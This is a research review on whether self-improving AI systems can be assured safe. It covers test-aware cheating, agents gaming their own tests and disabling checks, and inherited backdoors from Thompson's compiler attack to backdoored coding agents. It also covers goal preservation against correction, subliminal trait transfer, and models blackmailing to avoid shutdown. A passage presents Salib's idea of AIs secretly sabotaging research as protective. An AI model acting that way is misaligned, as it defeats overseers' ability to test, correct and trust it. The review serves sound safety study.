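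A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, took a couple of days and used only one task and one added line, chosen as the most telling.

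If real failures were five times as common as failures in tests, roughly the ratio in that experiment, 30,000 clean trials would support an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on the real failure rate. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to rare and serious failures.

Test recognition can also distort comparisons between versions. Cheating fell by 87% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 with the added line, but by only 40% without it. A gate based only on the first comparison would greatly overestimate the improvement. In a self-improvement loop, such a gate would favour versions that recognise tests better as well as versions that really behave better, and each round of selection could make the test results less reliable.

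Failures in tests remain informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes its surroundings are simulated. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real harm. A clean result is less convincing, however, if the model believed it was being tested.

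Developers can also collect evidence from real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But failures there can hurt people, and they count as evidence only if somebody notices them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, tracks the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

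## Systems that rewrite their own tests and inherit old faults

Some self-improving agents can change the tests used to decide which edits to keep, whereas a model that merely recognises a test can only distort its result. Developers let these agents write and update tests because people can't rewrite a full set after every edit, and because an agent that finds a new kind of bug should add a test for it. But a single edit can then change both the program and the tests used to judge whether the program improved.

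### Ten rounds of editing a program and its tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far scores on such tests can diverge from real performance. They had language models write programs that play old Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a basic set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the current code and the latest test results, then edited both the program and the tests. The tests gave the program a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests it passed. The researchers measured real performance separately, over 30 complete games. The model never saw these results, and they had no effect on the run.

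In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final self-score was at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the finished program played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 on all five games. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, its program earned 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. On Pong it got the lowest possible score, −21, and on Seaquest it got 0.

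Some programs never learned to play, and their tests were too easy to show it. Others learned to play and then got worse. In one Breakout run with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all its own tests throughout, so the agent had no sign that its edits were undoing earlier progress.

An agent that misunderstands how the ball bounces may, without cheating, build the same mistake into both the program and the test. Moser and colleagues had already proved that a measured score can rise while the true score falls, even if nobody changes the test. But agents do sometimes tamper with their checks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a run in which an agent scored highly by disabling the check for a problem instead of fixing the problem.

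The gap between self-scores and real scores also has a more ordinary cause, which is that the agents didn't know the hidden evaluation changed the conditions of play, for example by sometimes repeating the previous button press. A human tester who didn't know about these changes might also have been too optimistic. Guo and colleagues' experiment shows that a high self-score is weak evidence of real performance, but they did not compare the agents' tests with tests written by people, so it is unclear how much better human testers would have done.

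### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can show

Making an agent test itself more strictly can lead to worse programs. Guo and colleagues tried two rules in separate runs. One allowed only test edits that made the tests harder, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule led to lower real scores than having no rule for four of the six models tested. An agent can satisfy the first rule by adding hard tests of situations that rarely arise, and the second by beating a very weak opponent, while its program still gets worse.

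Guo and colleagues also give a formal limit for any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a good change, and β the chance that it accepts a bad one. Let d measure how well the evidence separates good changes from bad ones. If both kinds of change produce the same evidence equally often, d is 0, and if the evidence always tells them apart, d is 1. Then:

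α + β ≥ 1 − d

The gate accepts good changes with probability 1 − α and bad changes with probability β. Because its decision depends only on the evidence, these probabilities can differ by at most d. So 1 − α − β is at most d, which rearranges to the limit above.

If d is 0.1, for example, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. A gate that wrongly rejects 10% of good changes must then accept at least 80% of bad ones. When nearly every program gets a self-score close to 1.00, the self-score contributes little to d. Guo and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't mean an agent's own evidence is always this poor. The limit applies equally to outside evidence, which helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones better than the agent's own evidence does.

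### An audit that the agent can't see

Guo and colleagues' solution, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, leaves the agent free to write tests and use them for debugging. But before a new program replaces the current one, a fixed routine outside the agent's control plays both programs on a hidden set of games. It accepts the new program unless that program scores clearly worse. The audit depends on four conditions:

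- The agent can't choose the games or their settings, so it can't make the audit easier.
- The agent never sees the games, the settings or the scores, so it can't adapt its program to them.
- The agent learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected the program, so the audit score can't become a new target.
- After a rejection, the old program and the old tests both stay in place, so the next round doesn't build on the failed change.

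The audit was separate from the hidden evaluation that measured final performance. On Breakout, the final real scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | Hidden audit | Audit that reveals its scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
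| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models did better with the hidden audit than with no gate, and revealing the audit's scores never helped. But three runs is a small sample, and the results varied a lot. Doubao's best and worst runs under the hidden audit were 52 points apart.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the audit being external. In a smaller comparison, four models made the same number of proposals under each arrangement, and their real scores averaged 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate using the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Both gates keep the old program and tests after a rejection, which seems to account for most of the improvement. But in the larger experiment, the gate using the agent's own tests helped only some models, while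 the hidden audit helped all of them.

On three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons and made no difference in two. The audit can only reject worse programs, so it mostly preserves skills that an agent has already found. Two models still lost every point at Pong because the audit couldn't supply a better program.

A hidden audit also covers only a sample of games. In one long run, the audit accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 proposals, which prevented further losses but left the real score at 13.8.

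### A saved permission that went out of date

SEAL retests the current program in every round, but some self-improving systems score each program once and keep using that score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, show how a recorded score can keep a faulty program in use after a correct replacement is available. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that carry out protected actions, such as writing a file or releasing private data. The models had to make the programs more efficient without breaking any permission rule. A separate log recorded every action, so a program couldn't pass by refusing all requests.

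One of their examples goes like this:

1. The original program checks with a permission service before every protected action. Each full check costs 12 units.
2. A model edits the program to save money. The new version stores the service's answer and checks again only if the version number on the user's access token has changed. Looking up that number costs 1 unit.
3. The new version passes every test. It is correct at this point, because withdrawing permission from the token also changes its version number.
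4. The service introduces delegated permission, which means that one user's access can depend on another's. If someone withdraws the access further up the chain, the version number on the lower token stays the same.
5. The new version finds the same number as before, uses the stored answer and acts without permission. The original program still does a full check every time, so it correctly refuses.

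Nobody edited the program between steps 3 and 5. The rules changed around it, and the old test result no longer applied.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories, each a series of edits by one model, and introduced rules of this kind after four rounds. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then acted without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often refused actions that they should have carried out. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did all the original programs. Tests run before the change could not have revealed the problem, because delegated permission didn't exist yet.

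### Why old scores kept the faulty program running

New tests can reveal the fault once the rules have changed, but the system also has to act on the results. Zhang and colleagues put their tasks into two existing frameworks for improving programs. One was OpenEvolve, an open-source system, and the other used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring agents. They ran 48 histories and changed the permission rules after eight rounds.

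In 22 of these histories, selection by recorded scores was still picking a program that acted without permission when the experiment ended at round 100, even though the archive also contained a correct program. In one history, a program from round 3 had earned a score of 0.108 under the old tests, partly because it saved money on permission checks. It would have scored 0 under the new tests, but the system kept using the recorded score. The correct programs, from rounds 9 and 13, had recorded scores below 0.108, so the system kept choosing the program from round 3.

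GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor in all 22 histories, but other models can cause the same problem. On a task built with Casbin, a real library for enforcing permissions, relying on recorded scores kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories, including some that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited.

Re-testing the archive solved most of this. In the history above, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the model wrote any new code. Across all 48 histories, re-testing led to a program that passed the expanded set of tests. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 43 of the 48 programs were fully correct and three still acted without permission. With the old scores, six were fully correct and 25 acted without permission.

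One of the three remaining failures shows what the expanded tests missed. The program stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old answer for request B look current. The program passed every test that didn't mix requests in this order.

Zhang and colleagues also compared re-testing only the program that the system edits next with re-testing only the program that it runs. The first approach left 22 of 72 histories unsafe, while the second left none unsafe on the expanded tests, even when the system kept editing a faulty program. If checks take a lot of resources, testing should therefore start with the program about to run.

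### When every new proposal fails

A test gate can reject every bad proposal and still leave a bad program running, because many update procedures keep the current program if no proposal passes. This is sensible when the current program is safe, but not when it has just failed the same tests.

To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues started with 42 programs that had already failed and gave each one two proposed replacements. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no acceptable proposal for six of them, and Sonnet produced none for eight. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left the fault running, while going back to the original program restored safety. The proposals and test results were the same under both rules.

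In a longer experiment, the gate rejected the current program and both proposals 346 times, and each time the same unsafe code ran again. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of these cases. Stronger models usually found a repair quickly, but their intermediate programs were sometimes unsafe. All 66 histories with Sonnet ended with a correct program, but 39 had run an unsafe one at some point, which a test of only the final version would have missed.

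The success of a repair also depends on which version of the code the model edits. When three of the weaker models edited the faulty code, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with only one when they went back to the original code. The difference nearly disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet. Weaker models may build on a mistaken shortcut in the faulty program instead of removing it, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

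### What rollback and pausing achieved

Zhang and colleagues recommend "validated rollback". If the current program and all the proposals fail, the system looks for an earlier program that passes today's tests and runs it. The re-test matters because a program that passed earlier tests may fail today's. From each of 72 histories, they took the latest program that had passed the old tests and ran it under the new rules. Only 37 were fully correct, while 20 acted without permission and 15 made other mistakes.

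If no earlier program passes, the system can pause. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 24 histories by adding a requirement that made every existing program wrong, including the original. In 23 of them, the model wrote a correct program in the next round, and in the other it took two rounds. Pausing during that extra round prevented the unauthorized actions that the current program would have taken. Pausing also stops permitted work, so it suits a document service better than the controller of an aircraft in flight.

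Self-improvement was still useful with these safeguards. In 288 runs of 12 rounds each, validated rollback always ended with a fully correct program, and running costs fell by 43.5% on average. The ordinary procedure cut costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its final programs were fully correct. Some of the extra saving came from skipping necessary checks. The 43.5% figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the saving if each version does little work. When each version handled 100 batches of requests, the total cost including tests was about 65% of the original program's.

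The experiments had three advantages that a general AI system may lack. The researchers began with a program known to be correct, they could state the permission rules exactly, and they supplied new tests as soon as the rules changed. In ordinary use, someone has to notice that the rules have changed before supplying new tests. If the agent wrote those tests itself, re-testing would have the problem that Guo and colleagues found.

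There is also little other evidence to compare these results with. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found limited evidence about repairing faults across successor systems. Zhang and colleagues let agents improve their own instructions for handling airline and retail customers. The agents sometimes proposed unauthorised actions after a customer had withdrawn consent, but they did so about as often after six rounds of self-improvement as before. The strong effect in the small permission programs may therefore not occur in every kind of agent.

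### A fault that isn't in the source code

In all these cases, someone who read the program's code could find the fault. The classic example of an inherited fault is worse, because it leaves no trace in the source code. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described it in a lecture published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He gave the lecture in October 1983, according to research!rsc's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023).

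Like the verified compiler CakeML, the compiler in Thompson's example translates its own source code to build its successor. This lets information pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. In Thompson's first, harmless case, a programmer wants the compiler to accept a new symbol for a character whose code number is 11. The programmer writes the number into the source once and builds a new compiler. Because the new compiler translates the symbol correctly, the programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still produces it. Thompson calls this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

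A malicious change can spread in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also recognised its own source code and put both alterations into every new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who rebuilt the compiler from that clean source would still get a corrupted one. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

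### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Thompson's conclusion sounds hopeless because it seems to require a trustworthy compiler to build a trustworthy compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a check that needs much less, an independent compiler that isn't corrupted in the same way. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the check works as follows:

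1. Use the suspect compiler to translate its own source. If the result isn't identical to the suspect compiler, find out why before continuing.
2. Translate the same source with the independent compiler. The result will usually look different from the suspect compiler, but it should do the same job if the source is an honest description.
3. Use the result of step 2 to translate the source again.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

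If they match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source doesn't describe. The suspect compiler isn't used in steps 2 and 3, so it can't alter the result. Two compilers may translate the same program differently, but both translations should behave the same way. The compiler from step 2 should therefore produce exactly what an unaltered version of the suspect compiler would produce.

The independent compiler can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect these steps. It must interpret the source the same way the suspect compiler does. The source must be available, and the compiler it describes must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler recommends an independent compiler with a separate codebase, ideally one that the suspect compiler has never translated. An old compiler is especially useful, because its makers are unlikely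 to have planted an alteration aimed at a compiler that didn't exist yet.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves that the method works under its assumptions. The dissertation also applies the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, and detects the corruption.

A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source. The source may still contain a fault, which people can find by reading it, but reading only the latest source isn't always enough. An attacker could put a self-copying alteration into the source of version 2 and delete it from the source of version 3. If version 2 builds version 3, the alteration survives in the compiled version 3. Wheeler therefore advises repeating the check for every release, or at least regularly. This is harder for a system that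 produces several versions a day, but computers can do all the steps.

### What a second toolchain would be for a trained model

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) applies Thompson's question to three self-modifying coding agents, including Hyperagents and an altered Darwin Gödel Machine. Roesner and Kohno used misleading practice tasks to give each agent an insecure coding habit, then let the agents continue to improve on clean tasks. Afterwards, at least 28 of 30 solutions to new, ordinary tasks still had the weakness. The clean tasks didn't remove it because insecure code passed them just as well. A general security benchmark didn't remove it either.

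Only tests written with knowledge of the fault helped. They reduced insecure solutions to eight of 30 in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and to none in the other two agents, though one of those two kept a weaker form of the bad instruction.

Ordinary code review could have caught these faults because they were in the agents' written instructions and tools. The underlying language models didn't change. But when a company uses one model to help train the next, an inherited fault might be in the weights, where nobody can read it.

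To apply Wheeler's check to a trained model, people would have to decide what counts as the source code, the compiled program and the old compiler. The closest thing to source code is the training data together with the training program and its settings. The weights correspond to the compiled program. An older model that writes training examples or grades answers plays part of the old compiler's role. An independent toolchain might then use another company's model for that work, along with separately written training software.

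The final comparison would fail even if nothing was wrong, because another model would write different training examples and the successor would learn different things from them. Two correct compilers must produce programs that behave the same, since the programming language defines what the source code should do. An instruction such as "write useful training examples" has no single correct result, so two uncompromised models can follow it differently.

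Researchers could compare the two successors' behavior instead of their weights. But they could test only a sample of situations, and a fault might appear only in rare ones. Similarly, Wheeler points out that comparing two compilers on random test programs is extremely unlikely to expose an alteration like Thompson's, which acts only on particular programs.

Independent models are also harder to find than independent compilers. Models from different companies may share faults and find the same inputs hard because their training data overlaps. An older model, like Wheeler's old compilers, has had less chance to pick up faults from a newer one. But while an old compiler can do the whole job slowly, an old model may be unable to write the training program or judge the answers.

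Developers could still check that a model's weights came from a recorded training recipe and that nobody had altered them afterwards. If they recorded all the data, software, settings and random choices, another team could repeat the training, using compilers that had passed Wheeler's check, and see whether the weights matched. The team would have to control the small rounding differences that arise when many processors work in parallel, because these can grow during training. A match wouldn't show that an older model's examples, which would be part of the recipe, were free of faults, and training data can carry faults that people reading it would miss.

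## Whether goals survive self-modification

A successor can be free of inherited bugs and still be dangerous because its goals differ from those of the previous version. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect systems to preserve their goals when they modify themselves. A system whose goal is to win chess games will win fewer of them if its later versions have a different goal, so keeping the goal helps achieve it. Researchers call keeping the goal an instrumental aim because it helps with almost any final goal, and a system doesn't have to value it for its own sake.

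Whether Omohundro's argument holds depends on how a system evaluates changes to itself. If it always held, engineers could set the system's goals once and expect every later version to keep them.

### Three agents that evaluate the future differently

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and showed where it fails. At every step, an agent in their model chooses both an action and a change to itself, and no change is off limits. Its goal is a utility function, a rule that gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

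- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation by the goal it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on making the same decisions whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goal and takes into account how a change would affect its later decisions.

Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. Suppose a win scores 1, any other result scores 0, and each game counts 10% less than the one before. Winning every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the agent wins 80% of its games, it can expect a total of 8.

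It can leave itself alone or make one of two edits. The first uses the bug to make every result score 1. The edited agent would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so assume that it loses every game. The second edit improves its search for moves and lets it win 90% of its games. The three agents value these options as follows:

| Agent | No edit | Every result scores 1 | Better search | What it does |
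|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | 8 or 9 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | 8 | Any of the three |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | 9 | Improves its search |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, even if it foresees how badly it will play, because every result will then look perfect to it. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent can't see any difference between the options, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent rejects the harmful edit and still makes the useful one.

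The theorem doesn't quite cover the better search, because it assumes an agent that already chooses the best possible actions. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that every later version of such an agent also acts optimally by the original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already covered an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases the value it expects. That rule would protect even the ignorant agent, which would get three equal scores and do nothing. The 2016 theorem doesn't need the rule, because a realistic agent stays safe however it breaks ties.

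Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since it maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem is more useful as a warning about the other two designs. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do, which is rarely true when an agent judges a more capable successor. It covers only changes to the goal, not to the information the agent receives, so a realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

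### When the first goal is wrong

An agent that preserves its goal has the same reason to do so whether the goal is good or bad. Suppose the chess agent's designers realise they should have rewarded it for teaching beginners rather than beating them, and they try to correct its utility function. A realistic agent judges the correction by its current goal, which rates an agent that lets beginners win as nearly as bad as one that loses every game, so it has a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the main risk of the realistic design. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its designers correct it, and a goal-preserving agent isn't corrigible by default.

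A realistic agent that learns its goals from people will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning, if learning replaces its utility function with another. Designers could instead give it a fixed goal such as "do what people turn out to want", so that learning changes its estimate of what people want but not the goal itself, but they would have to define that goal correctly the first time. A realistic agent may also remove any habit of exploring that lowers its expected score, even if its designers added the habit to help it discover its mistakes.

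Goal preservation makes mistakes in the original specification harder to fix. Engineers can correct a bad requirement in ordinary software in the next release, but with a realistic agent they may have to get the requirements right before the agent is capable enough to resist correction.

### Why an AI system might decline to improve itself

Omohundro's agent improves itself and keeps its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) starts from the same premise but argues that an AI system often can't be sure an improved version would share its goals. The system would then have the same reasons people have to fear a more capable AI system, and so good reason not to build one.

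A successor may not serve the original system's goal, even if the system tries to pass that goal on. Salib considers several ways it could try, using the example of a system trained to make paper clips. If the system copies its own reward function, and that function rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. If both versions share a single reward function, they may still learn different goals from it. The first might have come to value bending metal, because bending usually earned a reward in training, while the second might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that. Casting would produce more paper clips, but the successor would be a failure by the first system's standard.

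Some simple AI systems have learned goals that differ from what their training rewarded. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed one key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

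Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: recognising the risk from a successor, improving themselves, and aligning a successor with their own goals. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Three of the six possible orders lead to self-improvement without a pause, but in all three the system learns to align a successor before it can recognise the risk. Salib thinks this is unlikely, because recognising the risk seems to be part of solving alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

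This argument is weakest where it infers that a system won't build a successor because the successor might have other goals. In the chess example, suppose the better search might change the agent's goal, and that the agent would never win another game if it did. The edit is worth 9 if the goal survives and 0 if it doesn't, so the realistic agent should still make it if the risk is below 1 in 9, or about 11%. If the agent also believes that without the edit there is a 50% chance people will replace it with a system that doesn't play chess, staying as it is will be worth only 4, and it should accept a risk of up to about 56%. A system with much more to gain from a successor could rationally accept an even higher risk.

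A system could also become more capable without training a new mind, by using faster hardware, writing itself better tools as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, or running temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware carries less risk but expects the gains to be limited, and warns that even a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. Copies can compete with one another if each copy's goals refer to itself. These replies make some kinds of self-improvement look risky, but a cautious system could still improve a good deal through the others.

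### When a company makes the decision

Salib's argument is about a system that decides for itself whether to improve. Today companies make that decision, and they may want a successor whose goals differ from the current model's. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human ability without self-improving systems. They could also use narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, or have millions of copies of a human-level system work together.

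Companies already use AI models to help build their successors, despite any reluctance the models might have. Anthropic, for example, had Claude autonomously train other models to do better on several public benchmarks, as part of its work on automating alignment research. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which covers only systems that get to choose, but it means the prediction has little bearing on how AI development currently works.

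For the argument to slow a company down, the model would have to act on its reluctance. It could refuse openly, and people could then decide whether to continue without it. Salib also imagines capable systems secretly corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and producing useless results. He presents this as a way AI systems might save people from building something worse. It would be disastrous for assurance, because a model that falsifies research to protect its goals could falsify safety tests for the same reason, and its developers would have no control over which projects it sabotaged.

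### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Everitt and colleagues write an agent's goal as a formula, which the agent can keep or replace. A trained language model has no such formula, and neither the model nor its developers can identify the weights that contain a goal. Salib makes the same point about the paper-clip system, which could copy its reward function but not the goals it had learned. For trained models, the practical question is which tendencies pass from one model to the next when the first produces the second's training data.

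Some traits pass from one model to another even when the training data seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and used what was left to train a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than before.

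The effect occurs with ordinary text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins became about 19 percentage points more common when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and about 18 points more common when the text contradicted the preference. A person reading the contradictory paraphrases would expect them to make the preference less common. In tests with 30 colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that a student sometimes picks up a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so checking only for the teacher's trait can miss the change.

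Filtering data by content therefore can't guarantee that a successor inherits nothing unwanted. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly.

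*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student learns to imitate those changes by acquiring a similar vector. The student then behaves as if someone had told it to love cats too.

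In a test of this explanation, cancelling the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers kept almost all of the preference from reaching the student. The explanation also helps predict which traits will spread. Steering couldn't make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and its students didn't learn those preferences either. Unrelated models represent the same idea by different patterns of activations, which may be why the effect mostly fails between them. A company that uses one of its models to train another from the same starting point therefore has more reason to worry than one that uses a competitor's model.

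### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons not to worry too much. To save computing resources, LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. The researchers found that a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

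The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in about 9% of its answers. A student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named it in 50% of answers with that prompt, but in only 13% without any system prompt. On this evidence, Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

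Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, although they see this as part of how the effect works, not as evidence against it. If the pattern holds for larger models, a company that trains all of a successor's weights faces less risk from this channel than one that adapts an existing model with low-rank training. It's unclear whether it does. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in several OpenAI models, but they trained the models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

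### Ten generations of owls

These experiments cover one step from teacher to student, but recursive self-improvement would involve many. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten steps. They trained the first model on 90 examples that named the owl. It then wrote 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only those made up of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these and wrote the numbers for the next generation.

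The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 56% in the next generation and 21% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Only the first generation had seen the word "owl" in its training examples, so the preference passed through ten rounds of training on numbers.

When the researchers removed the system prompt, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned an owl in any of their 180 answers. But on every question, their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original model's activations. With no system prompt, the original model now mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers. A behavioural test would have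 missed the preference that remained in the tenth generation. The same may be true of some of the cases where Nief and colleagues saw the effect vanish after they changed the prompt.

The 21% figure isn't an estimate for models in general. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. In another line, the first model kept writing words, so the filter removed nearly everything and the preference disappeared. The trait was also harmless and strong, and every generation started from the same original model. Ten steps are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear.

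### When traits grow stronger

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then repeatedly trained new models on earlier models' answers, which openly expressed the trait. When each round began with a fresh copy of the original model, the trait usually faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, it could last for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger.

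Increases were rare and depended on small details. In one experiment, optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and faded to almost nothing when it had trained on 26. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs with longer documents. The models also tended to become incoherent as the trait grew, and the most optimistic one eventually answered mostly in emojis.

By contrast, traits grew reliably over several rounds when each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. In some runs, the traits grew until they reached an extreme. The answers usually stayed readable, although the sentences became very short. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth.

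This second arrangement is closer to recursive self-improvement, because each version builds on the last and its own output serves as the standard. It is still simpler than what companies do, since real training also draws on human judgements and tasks with checkable answers. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how long a model trains on top of earlier versions of itself. Developers could periodically restart from a trusted older model, though they would have to repeat some of the training.

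### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers also need to know whether the values they teach a model will apply in situations they didn't train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model that learned it was about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent the shutdown. The other tests gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

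The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. The model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The model was never under threat and had no chance to do anything wrong, yet after this training it behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. It also did better on a separate, broader audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that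 step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

The test-like scenarios also created a problem for assurance. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on them reduced its blackmail rate almost to zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A gate that relied on the blackmail test would not have caught this misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

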